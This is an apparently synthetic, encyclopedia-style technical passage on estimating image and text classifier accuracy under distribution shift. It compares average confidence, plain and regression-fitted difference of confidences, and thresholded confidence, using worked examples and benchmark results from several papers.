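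Suppose half of the source predictions have a logit difference of 1 and half have a difference of 3. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.731 and 0.953. If the classifier is right on 64.0% of the first half and 98.3% of the second, the differences between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the logit difference, are about −0.09 and +0.09. They cancel, so the best temperature is 1. But the average confidence is 84.2% and the accuracy is 81.2%. This gap of 3 points remains after temperature scaling, so plain DoC's estimate is 3 points below AC's on every target dataset.

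The difference is usually small in practice. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) chose the temperature that makes average confidence equal to accuracy on held-out source data. Average confidence falls steadily as the temperature rises, so at most one temperature does this, and a simple search finds it. They compared this temperature with the ordinary log-loss temperature for eight image classifiers. The two agreed to two decimal places for one network, and the largest gap was 2.28 versus 2.14, for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. The log-loss temperature was lower for six of the eight, so it left their average confidence slightly above accuracy on the fitting data.

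AC and plain DoC give the same estimate if the owner uses the temperature of Clarté and colleagues and computes the source gap on the images used to fit it. With ordinary temperature scaling the two estimates are only close, and their average errors differed by less than one point on most of the datasets that Garg and colleagues used.

### Two methods called DoC

Guillory and colleagues define DoC as the difference $\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T$, but in their results they use "DoC" for an estimate of the fall in accuracy. They compute this estimate from the difference, using a regression fitted on labelled shifted datasets. They call the version without a regression "DoC-Feat".

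Later papers mostly use the name differently, for the version without a regression. Garg and colleagues call this version "DOC", note that it is the earlier paper's DoC-Feat, and refer to DOC with a fit when they add a regression. Li and colleagues also call the version without a regression "DoC". *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* does the same and mentions the older name as an alternative.

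The difference between fitted and plain DoC matters when comparing results across papers. On the natural shifts in the 2021 paper, the MAE was 5.0 points for fitted DoC and 7.2 for plain DoC. Later papers use the name DoC for the plain version, so the comparable figure is 7.2, because the 5.0 depends on labelled data that plain DoC doesn't use. Some printed formulas also contain sign errors, either adding an accuracy gap defined as source minus target to the source accuracy, or combining source error with a change in confidence as if the error were accuracy.

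### A forerunner in text classification

Elsahar and Gallé used the fall in average confidence two years before Guillory and colleagues, who do not cite them. They called it CONF, or CONF_CALIB after temperature scaling. They used it in a regression fitted on labelled text of other kinds, whereas plain DoC subtracts it from source accuracy. They therefore tested a forerunner of fitted DoC rather than plain DoC.

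The sentiment classification experiments used reviews from 21 Amazon product categories, the business-review site Yelp and the film site IMDB. Reviews with four or five stars counted as positive and the rest as negative. Training on each of the 23 kinds of text and testing on each of the others gave 506 shifts. The experiments on part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, used eight kinds of English text, which gave 56 shifts. The baseline always predicted the average drop seen on the other labelled datasets.

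| Method | MAE, sentiment | Largest error, sentiment | MAE, tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 5.20 | 12.77 | 1.06 |
| CONF | 2.85 | 8.86 | 0.89 |
| CONF_CALIB | 2.67 | 8.13 | 1.12 |

Using confidence nearly halved the average error for sentiment. For tagging, there was little room for improvement because always predicting the average drop was already off by only about one point, and temperature-scaled confidence did slightly worse than that. The best method for sentiment, with an MAE of 2.15, trained a second classifier to distinguish source text from target text using the first classifier's internal features.

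That method also failed when Elsahar and Gallé put one marker word at the start of every source review and another at the start of every target review. The markers made the two kinds of review trivial to tell apart but had no bearing on sentiment, and a shift that is easy to detect need not hurt accuracy. The method's MAE rose to 4.60, worse than the 4.35 from predicting the average drop. CONF and CONF_CALIB were much less affected, with MAEs of 2.88 and 2.81.

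Their scatter plots for sentiment also suggest why they needed a regression. The axis for the drop in accuracy runs to 30 points and the one for CONF only to 12, so subtracting the fall in confidence directly would probably have missed much of the largest drops. The relation between the two also varied with the kind of text the classifier was trained on, so no single multiple of the fall in confidence would have suited every classifier.

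## Learning the accuracy drop from the confidence drop

Plain DoC assumes that accuracy falls by one point for every point that average confidence falls. Fitted DoC uses a measured rate instead. The owner runs the classifier on several labeled, shifted datasets, records how far accuracy and confidence fall on each, and assumes that the relation between the two also holds on the target.

### Fitting the line

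The method has four steps:

1. Choose the *fitting shifts*, which are labelled datasets that differ from the source data in various ways.
2. Run the classifier on each fitting shift $j$ and record the fall in average confidence, $d_j = \text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_j$, and the fall in accuracy, $r_j = a_S - a_j$.
3. Fit a straight line to the points $(d_j, r_j)$ by least squares.
4. Compute the fall in average confidence on the unlabelled target, read the predicted fall in accuracy off the line, and subtract it from the source accuracy.

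Least squares picks the slope $b$ and intercept $c$ that minimise $\sum_j (r_j - c - b\,d_j)^2$. With $\bar d$ and $\bar r$ for the mean falls, the solution is

$$b = \frac{\sum_j (d_j - \bar d)(r_j - \bar r)}{\sum_j (d_j - \bar d)^2}, \qquad c = \bar r - b\,\bar d,$$

and the estimate for the target is

$$\text{fitted DoC} = a_S - c - b\,(\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T).$$

Take the X-ray classifier with a source accuracy of 76% and a source AC of 80%. Its owner makes three altered copies of the labelled source images and gets these results:

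| Fitting shift | AC | Accuracy | Fall in AC | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 76% | 70% | 4 | 6 |
| Noise | 70% | 64% | 10 | 12 |
| Low contrast | 64% | 52% | 16 | 24 |

The mean falls are 10 points in confidence and 14 points in accuracy. The slope is (6 × 8 + 0 × 2 + 6 × 10)/(36 + 0 + 36) = 1.5, and the intercept is 14 − 1.5 × 10 = −1. At the new hospital, AC is 62%, a fall of 18 points. The line therefore predicts a fall in accuracy of 1.5 × 18 − 1 = 26 points, which gives an estimate of 50%, compared with 58% from plain DoC. The regression removes an 8-point error if the true accuracy is 50%, but introduces an 8-point error if it is 58%.

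The slope is the number of points accuracy falls for each point that confidence falls. It estimates the $\beta$ of the previous section, where a prediction with confidence $p$ was right with probability $\alpha + \beta p$. Plain DoC is the special case with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

The intercept is the predicted fall in accuracy on a dataset where average confidence has not changed. Both falls are zero on source data, so a line that held for every dataset would have an intercept of zero. With the example's intercept of −1, the predicted accuracy on fresh source data would be 77%, but the actual accuracy is 76%. A clearly nonzero intercept usually means that the true relation is curved, or that the shifts used for fitting are too few or too scattered to determine the line.

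For the X-ray classifier, the formula simplifies to an estimated accuracy of 1.5 × AC − 43, in percentage points. Because the regression only rescales and shifts AC, fitted DoC ranks target datasets in the same order as AC and plain DoC, as long as the slope is positive. A slope above 1 also magnifies chance variation in AC. Here, an AC that is one point too high by chance raises the estimate by 1.5 points.

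The target in this example lies outside the range of the fitting shifts, whose largest fall in confidence was 16 points. If fitting shifts scatter around the line independently and to the same degree, the standard error of the line at a fall of $d$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{(d-\bar d)^2}{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)^2}},$$

where $m$ is the number of fitting shifts. Here that is nearly twice as large at 18 points as at 10. So mild fitting shifts are a poor basis for estimating accuracy under a severe one, even when the line is the right shape.

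### Paying for the labels

AC needs no labels and plain DoC needs only labelled source data, but fitted DoC also needs labelled data from shifted distributions. Corrupting source images is the easy way to get this data. Blurring a pneumonia patient's X-ray doesn't change the diagnosis, so the original label still applies and the only further step is to run the classifier on the blurred image. Fitting on natural shifts would require collecting X-rays from several other hospitals and having radiologists label them.

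A few such datasets can be enough. Elsahar and Gallé repeated their text experiments with different numbers of labelled kinds of text, making five random selections for each number. The error shrank as they added more kinds, but they judged it acceptable with only three. For sentiment, where each test set had 1,000 reviews, three kinds require about 3,000 labelled reviews. They also tried a regression on all their measures of shift together, but it did no better than the best single measure, perhaps because there were so few points to fit.

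Every classifier needs its own line, because classifiers differ in how far their confidence falls when their accuracy does. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, count this as a drawback of DoC, since an organisation that keeps trying new models has to repeat the fitting for each one. The labels can be reused, though, so a new X-ray classifier has to be run on the fitting images but radiologists don't have to label them again.

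Pham and colleagues train one neural network to predict accuracy for a pool of models, and give each model a short list of numbers that describes it. For a new model, they adjust only that list, using labelled datasets, which takes a minute or two. In their tests on five image classifiers, the network's MAE was 3.8 points, compared with 16.6 for DoC, which systematically overestimated accuracy. Training the network took tens of thousands of labelled sample sets, whereas a line can be fitted to a few points.

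### A line that is exact until a new group arrives

A simple example shows both why fitting can work very well and how it fails. Suppose that all images belong to one of two groups. The classifier gets every image in group A right, with a mean confidence of 0.97. In group B it gets 40% right, with a mean confidence of 0.75. If a share $w$ of the images comes from group A, then

$$a = 0.4 + 0.6\,w, \qquad \text{AC} = 0.75 + 0.22\,w.$$

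The source data are 90% group A and 10% group B, so accuracy is 0.94 and AC is 0.948. These differ by less than a point, so no problem is visible in the source averages. On the shift used for fitting, which has equal shares of both groups, accuracy falls to 0.70 but AC falls only to 0.86. Accuracy drops 24 points and AC drops 8.8, so the slope is 24/8.8 = 2.73.

This slope is exact for every mix of the two groups, because accuracy changes by 0.6 and AC by 0.22 per unit of $w$, and 0.6/0.22 ≈ 2.73. One labelled fitting shift is enough to find the slope, with the source data as the other point on the line. On a target with 20% group A and 80% group B, fitted DoC predicts the true accuracy of 52%, while plain DoC predicts 78.6%.

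Suppose a third group, absent from all the shifts used for fitting, makes up 40% of the target, while the remaining 60% keeps the source's mix of A and B. The classifier gets only 20% of the new group right, with a mean confidence of 0.80. The true accuracy is 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.644, and AC is 0.6 × 0.948 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.889. Confidence has fallen by 5.9 points, from which the fitted line predicts a 16.1-point fall in accuracy. The resulting accuracy estimate is about 78%, more than 13 points too high.

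| Target | True accuracy | AC | Plain DoC | Fitted DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 70.0 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 70.0 |
| 20% A, 80% B | 52.0 | 79.4 | 78.6 | 52.0 |
| 54% A, 6% B, 40% new group | 64.4 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 77.9 |

Fitted DoC is still the best of the three on the last target, but the owner can't tell that it is no longer exact, because a mix of about 63% group A and 37% group B would also have an AC of 88.9%. For that mix, the estimate of 77.9% would be correct.

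On a plot of accuracy against confidence, all mixes of A and B lie on the straight line between the points for the two groups. At a confidence of 0.80, the accuracy on this line is 54%. The new group has an accuracy of 20%, which is 34 points below the line. Since it makes up 40% of the target, the whole target lies 13 points below the line. Including the new group in the shifts used for fitting would help only partly, because mixes of three groups fill a triangle on the plot and no single line can pass through all of them.

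A new group can also lie above the line. If the classifier got 70% of the third group right, again with a mean confidence of 0.80, the true accuracy would be 84.4%. Fitted DoC would still predict 77.9%, which is 6.5 points too low. Plain DoC would predict 88.1%, which is 3.7 points too high, so the regression would make the estimate less accurate.

### Twelve networks and three groups of shifts

Guillory and colleagues tested fitted DoC on twelve ImageNet networks. Nine were trained in the ordinary way: AlexNet, VGG-19, five ResNets of different depths, a ResNeXt and a Wide ResNet. The other three were trained on images artificially altered with AugMix, DeepAugment, or both. They fitted a separate line for each network and averaged the errors over all twelve.

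They divided the shifts into three groups and never tested a line on the group it came from:

- The noise and weather group has eleven kinds of corruption: three kinds of noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness, contrast, pixelation, elastic distortion and JPEG compression.
- The blur group has eight: motion, defocus, glass, zoom and Gaussian blur, along with speckle noise, spatter and changes in colour saturation.
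- The natural group has six datasets: the three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ImageNet-Rendition and ImageNet-Sketch.

The aim was to keep similar shifts together, so that a line fitted on one group would not be tested on shifts much like those it was fitted on. The separation is imperfect because speckle noise is in the blur group, apart from the other kinds of noise. Moving from one corruption group to the other is therefore a milder test than moving from corruptions to natural shifts. The researchers were mainly concerned with the second test, because corruptions are easy to make in large numbers but classifiers in use encounter natural shifts.

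In the main experiment, the lines were fitted on the noise and weather group. The table gives the MAE in percentage points on the other two groups. The last six methods use the same regression as fitted DoC, but replace the fall in confidence with other measures of shift.

| Method | Blur group | Natural group |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| AC | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Plain DoC | 4.3 | 7.2 |
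| Fitted DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Change in entropy | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Rotation prediction | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Discriminator, AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Discriminator, A-proxy | 5.2 | 33.5 |

The paper reports AC's error on natural shifts as 9.2 points in its text and 8.7 in its table. Fitted DoC reduces the error by 46% from the first figure or 43% from the second, so the discrepancy matters little.

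On natural shifts, the regression removed more of the error than the correction for the source gap did. On the blur group, nearly all of the reduction came from the correction, and the regression removed only 0.4 points more. Guillory and colleagues give intervals of ±1.0 points around the natural-shift error for fitted DoC and ±1.6 for plain DoC, and the two intervals overlap slightly.

Both methods' errors varied widely between datasets. AC was already within 5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and on the easiest version of ImageNet-V2. It did much worse on ImageNet-Rendition and ImageNet-Sketch, many of whose images aren't photographs. Fitted DoC cut the error by nearly half on each of the six datasets, but its error on renditions and sketches was still larger than AC's error on the other four, which consist of photographs.

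When the researchers replaced the line with a more flexible model, a small three-layer neural network, fitted DoC was still the best method on natural shifts, and only confidence and entropy beat AC there. The limit seems to be how much can be learned about natural shifts from the corruptions, not the use of a straight line.

Averaging the outputs of several networks also gives better confidences, but it takes more compute than fitted DoC. Such ensembles had done best in an earlier large study of confidence under shift. On both corruptions and natural shifts, DoC estimated the accuracy of a single 101-layer ResNet better than average confidence estimated the accuracy of an ensemble of all five ResNets. Applying DoC to the ensemble also improved the estimates of its accuracy.

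### Measuring how far the data have moved

The rival approach measured how different the target images were from the source images and predicted a larger fall in accuracy for a larger difference. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) had done this with a large collection of labelled sample sets. It used linear regression to predict accuracy from a distance, and a neural network to predict it from a richer description of each dataset. It found the relation regular enough to make prediction feasible on digits and on photographs of objects.

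Most of these measures work on a network's *activations*, the numbers in its last layer before the logits. Guillory and colleagues tried four kinds:

- *Maximum mean discrepancy*, in the simple form they used, is the distance between the average activations on source and target images, $\lVert \bar f_S - \bar f_T \rVert$.
- *Fréchet distance* adds a term for differences in how the activations vary and how they correlate with one another.
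- A *discriminator*, which Elsahar and Gallé had used on text, learns to tell source images from target images. Its success measures the shift, either as an AUC or as the A-proxy distance, $2(1 - 2 \times \text{error})$, which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation.
- *Rotation prediction* trains a linear model to recognise whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Its accuracy on the target images serves as a sign of how well the activations still work there.

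When the regression was fitted on one group of corruptions and tested on the other, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as DoC did. On natural shifts, its error was more than twice that of fitted DoC and also larger than that of AC, which needs no regression. The researchers point out that they would have had little reason to prefer confidence to distance if they had tested only on corruptions.

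The discriminator did worst. With the A-proxy distance, its error on natural shifts was 33.5 points, ten points worse than assuming that accuracy had not changed. Yet across all networks and natural datasets, the discriminator's measures had the second-highest correlation with the fall in accuracy, behind the measures based on confidence. The correlation describes the best line one could draw after seeing the accuracies on natural shifts, but the regression was fitted only to corruptions, and its line was wrong for natural shifts. A high correlation between a measure and accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a line fitted to other shifts will give good estimates.

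A discriminator could mislead because how easily it tells two datasets apart may not reflect how much accuracy falls between them. Sketches are very easy to tell from photographs, whether or not a classifier recognises what they show. The photographs in ImageNet-V2 should be hard to tell from the original ones, but accuracy on one version still fell by nearly 12 points. Elsahar and Gallé showed the same weakness in text by adding marker words to their reviews.

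Confidence has an advantage because it comes from the layer where the classifier makes its decision. A change in the images that doesn't affect the decision can move the activations a long way, but it mostly leaves confidence unchanged. Entropy comes from the same layer and was the only other measure in the regression to beat AC on natural shifts. For one image it is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is larger when the probabilities are spread more evenly. Unlike confidence, it depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. With probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, entropy is 0.83, and with 0.665, 0.168 and 0.167 it is 0.87, although confidence is the same. This extra information made the estimates worse, with an error of 7.5 points against 5.0 for confidence.

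Later researchers have also been sceptical of distances. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the correlation between distance and accuracy as often inconsistent, and Li and colleagues object that such methods need source data at every new estimate, a further regression model, or both. But the 2026 method of Pham and colleagues uses three distances between activations, and it did far better than DoC in their tests. It learned from a much wider range of shifts than the eleven corruptions used in 2021. Distances may therefore have failed in 2021 as much because of the narrow choice of shifts for fitting as because of distance itself.

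### When the fitting shifts are the wrong ones

The choice of fitting shifts also mattered for confidence. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines on the blur group, the error of fitted DoC on natural shifts was 6.6 points instead of 5.0, compared with 7.2 for DoC without fitting. Most of the regression's benefit on natural shifts therefore depended on which corruptions the researchers chose, and an owner without labelled natural data could not have known which choice was better. The error for entropy rose more, from 7.5 to 9.6 points, which was slightly worse than AC.

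In the main experiment, fitted DoC improved on AC for six of the eight corruptions in the blur group but did worse for defocus blur and Gaussian blur. The researchers had no explanation and called for further work. Both blurs smooth the whole image evenly, and the fitting shifts contained no blur. These two corruptions may lie above the fitted line, like the easier version of the third group in the example, in which case a correction learned from noise and weather would be too large. This does not show in averages over all eight corruptions, but an owner whose new machine produces slightly unfocused images would be better off with AC.

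On natural shifts, fitted DoC predicted accuracy better than AC for every network except the one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, and the improvement was much smaller than usual for the network trained with AugMix alone. Guillory and colleagues suggest that the measured drops in confidence were inaccurate because the corrupted images were compared with clean source images, whereas these networks had trained on altered ones.

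The accuracies suggest that corruptions are a poor guide for networks trained on altered images. The nine networks with ordinary training all lost more accuracy on corruptions than on natural shifts, but the network trained with both kinds of altered images lost the same amount on each. The extra training had made corruptions much easier but natural shifts only a little easier. Corrupted images resemble this network's training images much more than sketches do, so there is little reason to expect confidence and accuracy to be related in the same way on both. It is therefore better not to fit the line on alterations that resemble those used in training. This can be difficult, because altering the training images is a common way to make a classifier more robust.

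### Still too optimistic

Guillory and colleagues plotted predicted against actual drops in accuracy for all twelve networks on the six natural datasets. The confidence-based methods underestimated the drop at nearly every point, and the error tended to grow with the size of the drop. Fitting a line had reduced the overestimate of accuracy but not eliminated it.

If nearly all the errors have the same sign, the MAE is close to the size of the average signed error, so fitted DoC overestimated accuracy on natural shifts by about 5 points on average. Accuracy fell by about 23 points, while fitted DoC predicted a drop of roughly 18 points and plain DoC roughly 16.

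An owner could try to correct the overestimate by fitting the line on natural shifts. The researchers also fitted lines this way and tested them on corruptions. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

| Method | Noise and weather group | Blur group |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Plain DoC | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| DoC fitted on the other corruption group | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| DoC fitted on the natural group | 7.0 | 9.6 |

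Lines fitted to natural shifts did worse than plain DoC on both groups of corruptions, and worse than AC on the blur group. Entropy did poorly in this direction, with errors of 14.6 and 18.6 points. The Fréchet distance, which had done poorly on natural shifts, was the best of the fitted methods here, with errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points. Having only six datasets for fitting may have contributed to the errors, but a rough calculation suggests that the slope was the main problem.

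On natural shifts, accuracy fell by 23.4 points and plain DoC's estimates were about 7.2 points too high, so average confidence fell by about 16 points, giving a slope of about 1.44. On the blur group, accuracy fell by 32.8 points and plain DoC was off by 4.3. If those errors were also mostly overestimates, confidence fell by about 28.5 points and the slope was only about 1.15. Applying the natural-shift slope to the blur group predicts a 41-point fall in accuracy. The resulting accuracy estimate is about 8 points too low, which is not far from the measured error of 9.6. These slopes are only approximate because they come from averages over twelve networks and ignore any intercept.

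The same calculation explains why the predictions in the main experiment were too optimistic. A slope learned on corruptions is too shallow for natural shifts, so it predicts too small a drop in accuracy. Applying a slope learned on natural shifts to corruptions has the opposite effect. The relation between confidence and accuracy can be different again on ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because a classifier got them wrong, and on the unfamiliar subclasses of BREEDS. One cannot tell from the confidences on the target data which slope applies.

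## Errors of the two estimates across image and text datasets

Without labelled shifted data, a model's owner can't fit a line and has to use AC or plain DoC directly. Garg and colleagues tested both estimates this way in 2022, on images and text. They trained a DenseNet-121 network on photographs, satellite images and cell images, then repeated the tests with a ResNet of 18 or 50 layers. They adapted DistilBERT, a small language model, for text and used a plain four-layer network for digits. They trained each classifier four times from different random starts and averaged the errors. They computed every estimate twice, once from the raw softmax probabilities and once after temperature scaling on held-out source data.

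For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the corrupted target data are the usual 95 sets. The natural target data are more of a mixture:

- CIFAR-10 has a single natural target, a freshly collected test set called CIFAR-10v2.
- ImageNet has the three versions of ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. A smaller version of the test, with 200 classes, adds ImageNet-R.
- MNIST has QMNIST (more digits from the same origin), USPS (digits from the post) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).
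- The satellite networks learned from images taken between 2002 and 2012. Their twelve targets cover two later periods, each for the whole world and for five separate regions.
- The cell networks name the genetic treatment that a cell received, and have three targets.
- The review classifier predicts one to five stars, and has two targets.
- The comment classifier decides whether a comment is toxic, and has 18 targets.

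The table shows the MAE in percentage points before → after temperature scaling. The networks for photographs, satellite images and cells are DenseNets.

| Source data | AC, natural | Plain DoC, natural | AC, corruptions | Plain DoC, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 18.1 → 6.0 | 8.1 → 5.8 | 24.6 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 7.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 22.1 → 8.6 | 15.2 → 7.8 | 32.4 → 13.4 | 25.0 → 12.4 |
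| CIFAR-10 | 9.9 → 6.9 | 7.3 → 6.1 | 16.5 → 11.9 | 13.9 → 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | – | 23.6 → 13.1 | 14.6 → 10.1 |
| MNIST | 21.2 → 14.8 | 20.2 → 14.6 | – | – |
| Satellite images | 33.5 → 12.8 | 5.9 → 4.5 | – | – |
| Cell images | 7.9 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 6.0 | – | – |
| Reviews | 8.0 → 2.4 | 2.4 → 2.3 | – | – |
| Comments | 16.8 → 11.0 | 13.3 → 11.0 | – | – |

With raw probabilities, plain DoC has a lower error than AC in every row, often by a wide margin. Scaling removes most of that advantage, and both estimates are then off by between 2 and 15 points, depending on the data. If new reviewers hardly changed the classifier's accuracy, the small error on reviews is weaker evidence that the estimates work, because even predicting no change would have given a small error.

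### What temperature scaling changes

Where AC and plain DoC both overestimate accuracy, their errors differ by the source gap, so the table shows roughly how overconfident each network was on source data. On ImageNet corruptions the raw errors differ by 11 points, so the network's average confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs must have been about 11 points above its accuracy. After scaling, the errors differ by 0.6 points. For the satellite network, the raw errors differ by nearly 28 points.

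But scaling must do more than remove the source gap, because plain DoC already subtracts that gap and still improves with scaling. Its error on ImageNet corruptions falls from 13.6 points to 7.9. Scaling helps because an overconfident network's raw confidences cluster near 100%, which leaves little room for them to differ between datasets.

Suppose a two-class classifier's logits differ by 6 on every source image and by 4 on every target image. At a temperature of 1, its confidence is 99.8% on source images and 98.2% on target images, a fall of 1.6 points. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 95.3% and 88.1%, a fall of 7.2 points. If accuracy fell by 10 points, plain DoC would be 8.4 points too high at the first temperature and 2.8 at the second. (In the earlier example with logit differences of 2 and 1, a higher temperature made the fall smaller. Those confidences started much further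 from 100%.)

Scaling therefore reduces AC's error in two ways. The error on ImageNet corruptions fell by 16 points, of which about 10.5 came from the smaller source gap and 5.5 from the larger fall in confidence. Longer training may partly explain why the raw errors were so much worse on the 200-class version. Garg and colleagues could make only 10 passes through the data for full ImageNet but made 50 for the smaller set, and longer training tends to push confidences towards 100%.

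Li and colleagues provide a rough check on the second effect. They compared their two ways of removing the source gap, choosing a temperature and subtracting from unscaled confidences. Both remove the gap completely on source data, so any difference in their errors must come from how far confidence falls under shift. Across 197 shifts, made up of corrupted CIFAR images and skin photographs from seven outside collections, the mean error was 7.3 points with the temperature and 10.4 with subtraction. These averages pool top-class probability with three other confidence scores, so 10.4 is not the error of plain DoC alone, but the direction agrees with the 2022 results.

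Temperature scaling didn't eliminate the difference in error between AC and DoC on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, plain DoC's error was still three points lower than AC's with both networks, which suggests that the temperature with the lowest log loss left average confidence about three points above accuracy on source data. On cell images, AC's error was about one point lower with both networks. That would happen if scaling lowered confidence too far and left the classifier slightly underconfident on source data. Plain DoC would then add a point to an estimate that was already too high.

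### The satellite images

Temperature scaling appears to fail on satellite images. It reduced AC's error from 33.5 to 12.8 points, but DoC without scaling was off by only 4.5 points. This could suggest that satellite images have some special property that scaling can't handle.

The spread between the four training runs suggests a more mundane explanation, that scaling worked in three runs and did nothing in the fourth. The standard deviation of AC's error across runs was 0.1 points before scaling and 12.1 points after, almost as large as the mean. Since errors can't be negative, the runs must have had very uneven results. Three runs with an error of 5.9 points and one with 33.7 would give the published mean and standard deviation, and 33.7 is almost the same as the error without scaling.

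Plain DoC's figures also fit this reading. Three runs at 4.0 points and one at its unscaled 5.9 would average 4.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, close to the published 0.8. With ResNet-50, where the runs agreed closely, scaling cut AC's error on the same twelve targets from 34.6 points to 5.0, and plain DoC's from 5.6 to 3.5. Garg and colleagues don't comment on the uneven runs, but satellite images are probably not an exception, and 12.8 is a poor guide to AC's error on them.

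That one run is some evidence in favour of plain DoC, since the failed calibration added about 28 points to AC's error but only about 2 to plain DoC's. Plain DoC subtracts whatever gap between average confidence and accuracy remains on source data. Someone using AC could have caught the problem without target labels by comparing average confidence on source data with source accuracy after scaling, because the confidence would have been nearly 30 points too high.

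The MNIST results also varied much more after scaling, with the standard deviation for AC rising from 0.2 to 3.9 points. One failed run out of four would roughly explain that as well, in which case the error in the other three was closer to 13 points than 15.

### Mostly too high

Garg and colleagues also plotted estimated against true accuracy, with one point per target dataset, and report that for every method except their own the fitted line lay far from the diagonal where the two are equal. Their averages suggest that plain DoC's estimates were too high on practically all the CIFAR-10 targets. AC's raw error exceeds plain DoC's by 2.63 points both on the natural target and on average over the 95 corruptions. On any target where plain DoC was too low, adding the source gap back would have cancelled some of the error and reduced AC's disadvantage, so two such different groups would be unlikely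 to agree to a hundredth of a point. The ResNet shows the same pattern, with a difference of 2.57 points in both groups.

On ImageNet the match is less exact, at 10.0 points for natural shifts and 11.1 for corruptions. Plain DoC may have been about two points too low on one of the four natural targets, which would explain the difference. The most likely target is the easiest version of ImageNet-V2, on which accuracy usually goes up.

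Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, directly measured the direction of the estimates' errors. They used eleven image benchmarks, including CIFAR, satellite images, tissue slides and all four BREEDS datasets, and applied temperature scaling throughout. Some of their networks were trained only on source data, while others were also trained on unlabelled target images.

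| | AC | Plain DoC |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, points | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Share of estimates that were too high | 88% | 83% |
| Average error of those estimates, points | 11.8 | 12.2 |

Given these figures, the remaining estimates must have been less than two points too low on average. Both methods therefore usually overestimate accuracy by a lot, and their occasional underestimates are small. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target images indistinguishable in their internal features. For those networks, 98% of each method's estimates were too high.

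Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the overestimate grew as the true accuracy fell, so subtracting ten points from every estimate wouldn't correct them. It would make the estimate too low under a mild shift, where it was already nearly right, and leave it too high under a severe one. In their October 2026 tests of more recent networks, Li and colleagues found that uncorrected confidence still consistently overestimated performance, whether they measured it by accuracy or by several other scores.

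### The same contest in 2026

In June 2026, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* tested AC and plain DoC again on most of the 2022 datasets, using newly trained networks saved at several points during training. The table compares them with average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method proposed by Garg and colleagues, which counts the target predictions with confidence above a threshold. Figures are MAE in points. The two BREEDS rows are averages over its four datasets.

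| Test group | AC | Plain DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-100, "natural" | 13.0 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 21.3 | 21.4 | 19.5 |
| ImageNet, natural | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.1 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| 200 classes, natural | 12.5 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| 200 classes, corruptions | 8.0 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
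| Satellite images | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| BREEDS, familiar subclasses | 10.1 | 10.5 | 5.9 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| Average of all 18 groups | 12.3 | 12.7 | 8.5 |

The best methods in the comparison had average errors of 6.5 to 8.5 points. AC and plain DoC did better than only two of the other methods, one that reweights source errors (13.8) and one that counts disagreements between two networks (14.9).

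The paper's appendix defines both baselines but doesn't mention temperature scaling, though the researchers appear to have used it. Without scaling, the two estimates differed by 28 points on satellite images in 2022. Here they differ by at most 1.1 points in any group, and AC is only 4 points off on satellite images. Because the gap between confidence and accuracy on the source data was so small, plain DoC's correction made little difference, and its error was slightly larger than AC's in 14 of the 18 groups.

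The CIFAR results may be unreliable. The comparison lists the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set as a natural shift, although it isn't shifted. Plain DoC should be almost exact there because two samples from one distribution have nearly the same confidence gap, and ATC should be almost exact too, but both were off by about 13 points. The most likely cause is that the "source" images included some that the networks had trained on, which makes source accuracy far too high and distorts every estimate that starts from it. This would also explain why the CIFAR errors are so much larger than in 2022, while the ImageNet errors hardly changed. On CIFAR-100 corruptions, for example, scaled AC was off by 21.3 points, compared with 13.1 in 2022. Without the four CIFAR groups, the average errors are 11.5 points for AC, 12.0 for plain DoC and 6.7 for ATC, so the two simple estimates still have larger errors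 than ATC.

The MNIST results are the most unusual. AC and plain DoC beat every other method in the comparison, the best of which was off by 6.0 points. In 2022, the result on the same three targets was the reverse, with scaled AC off by 14.8 points and ATC by 2.4.

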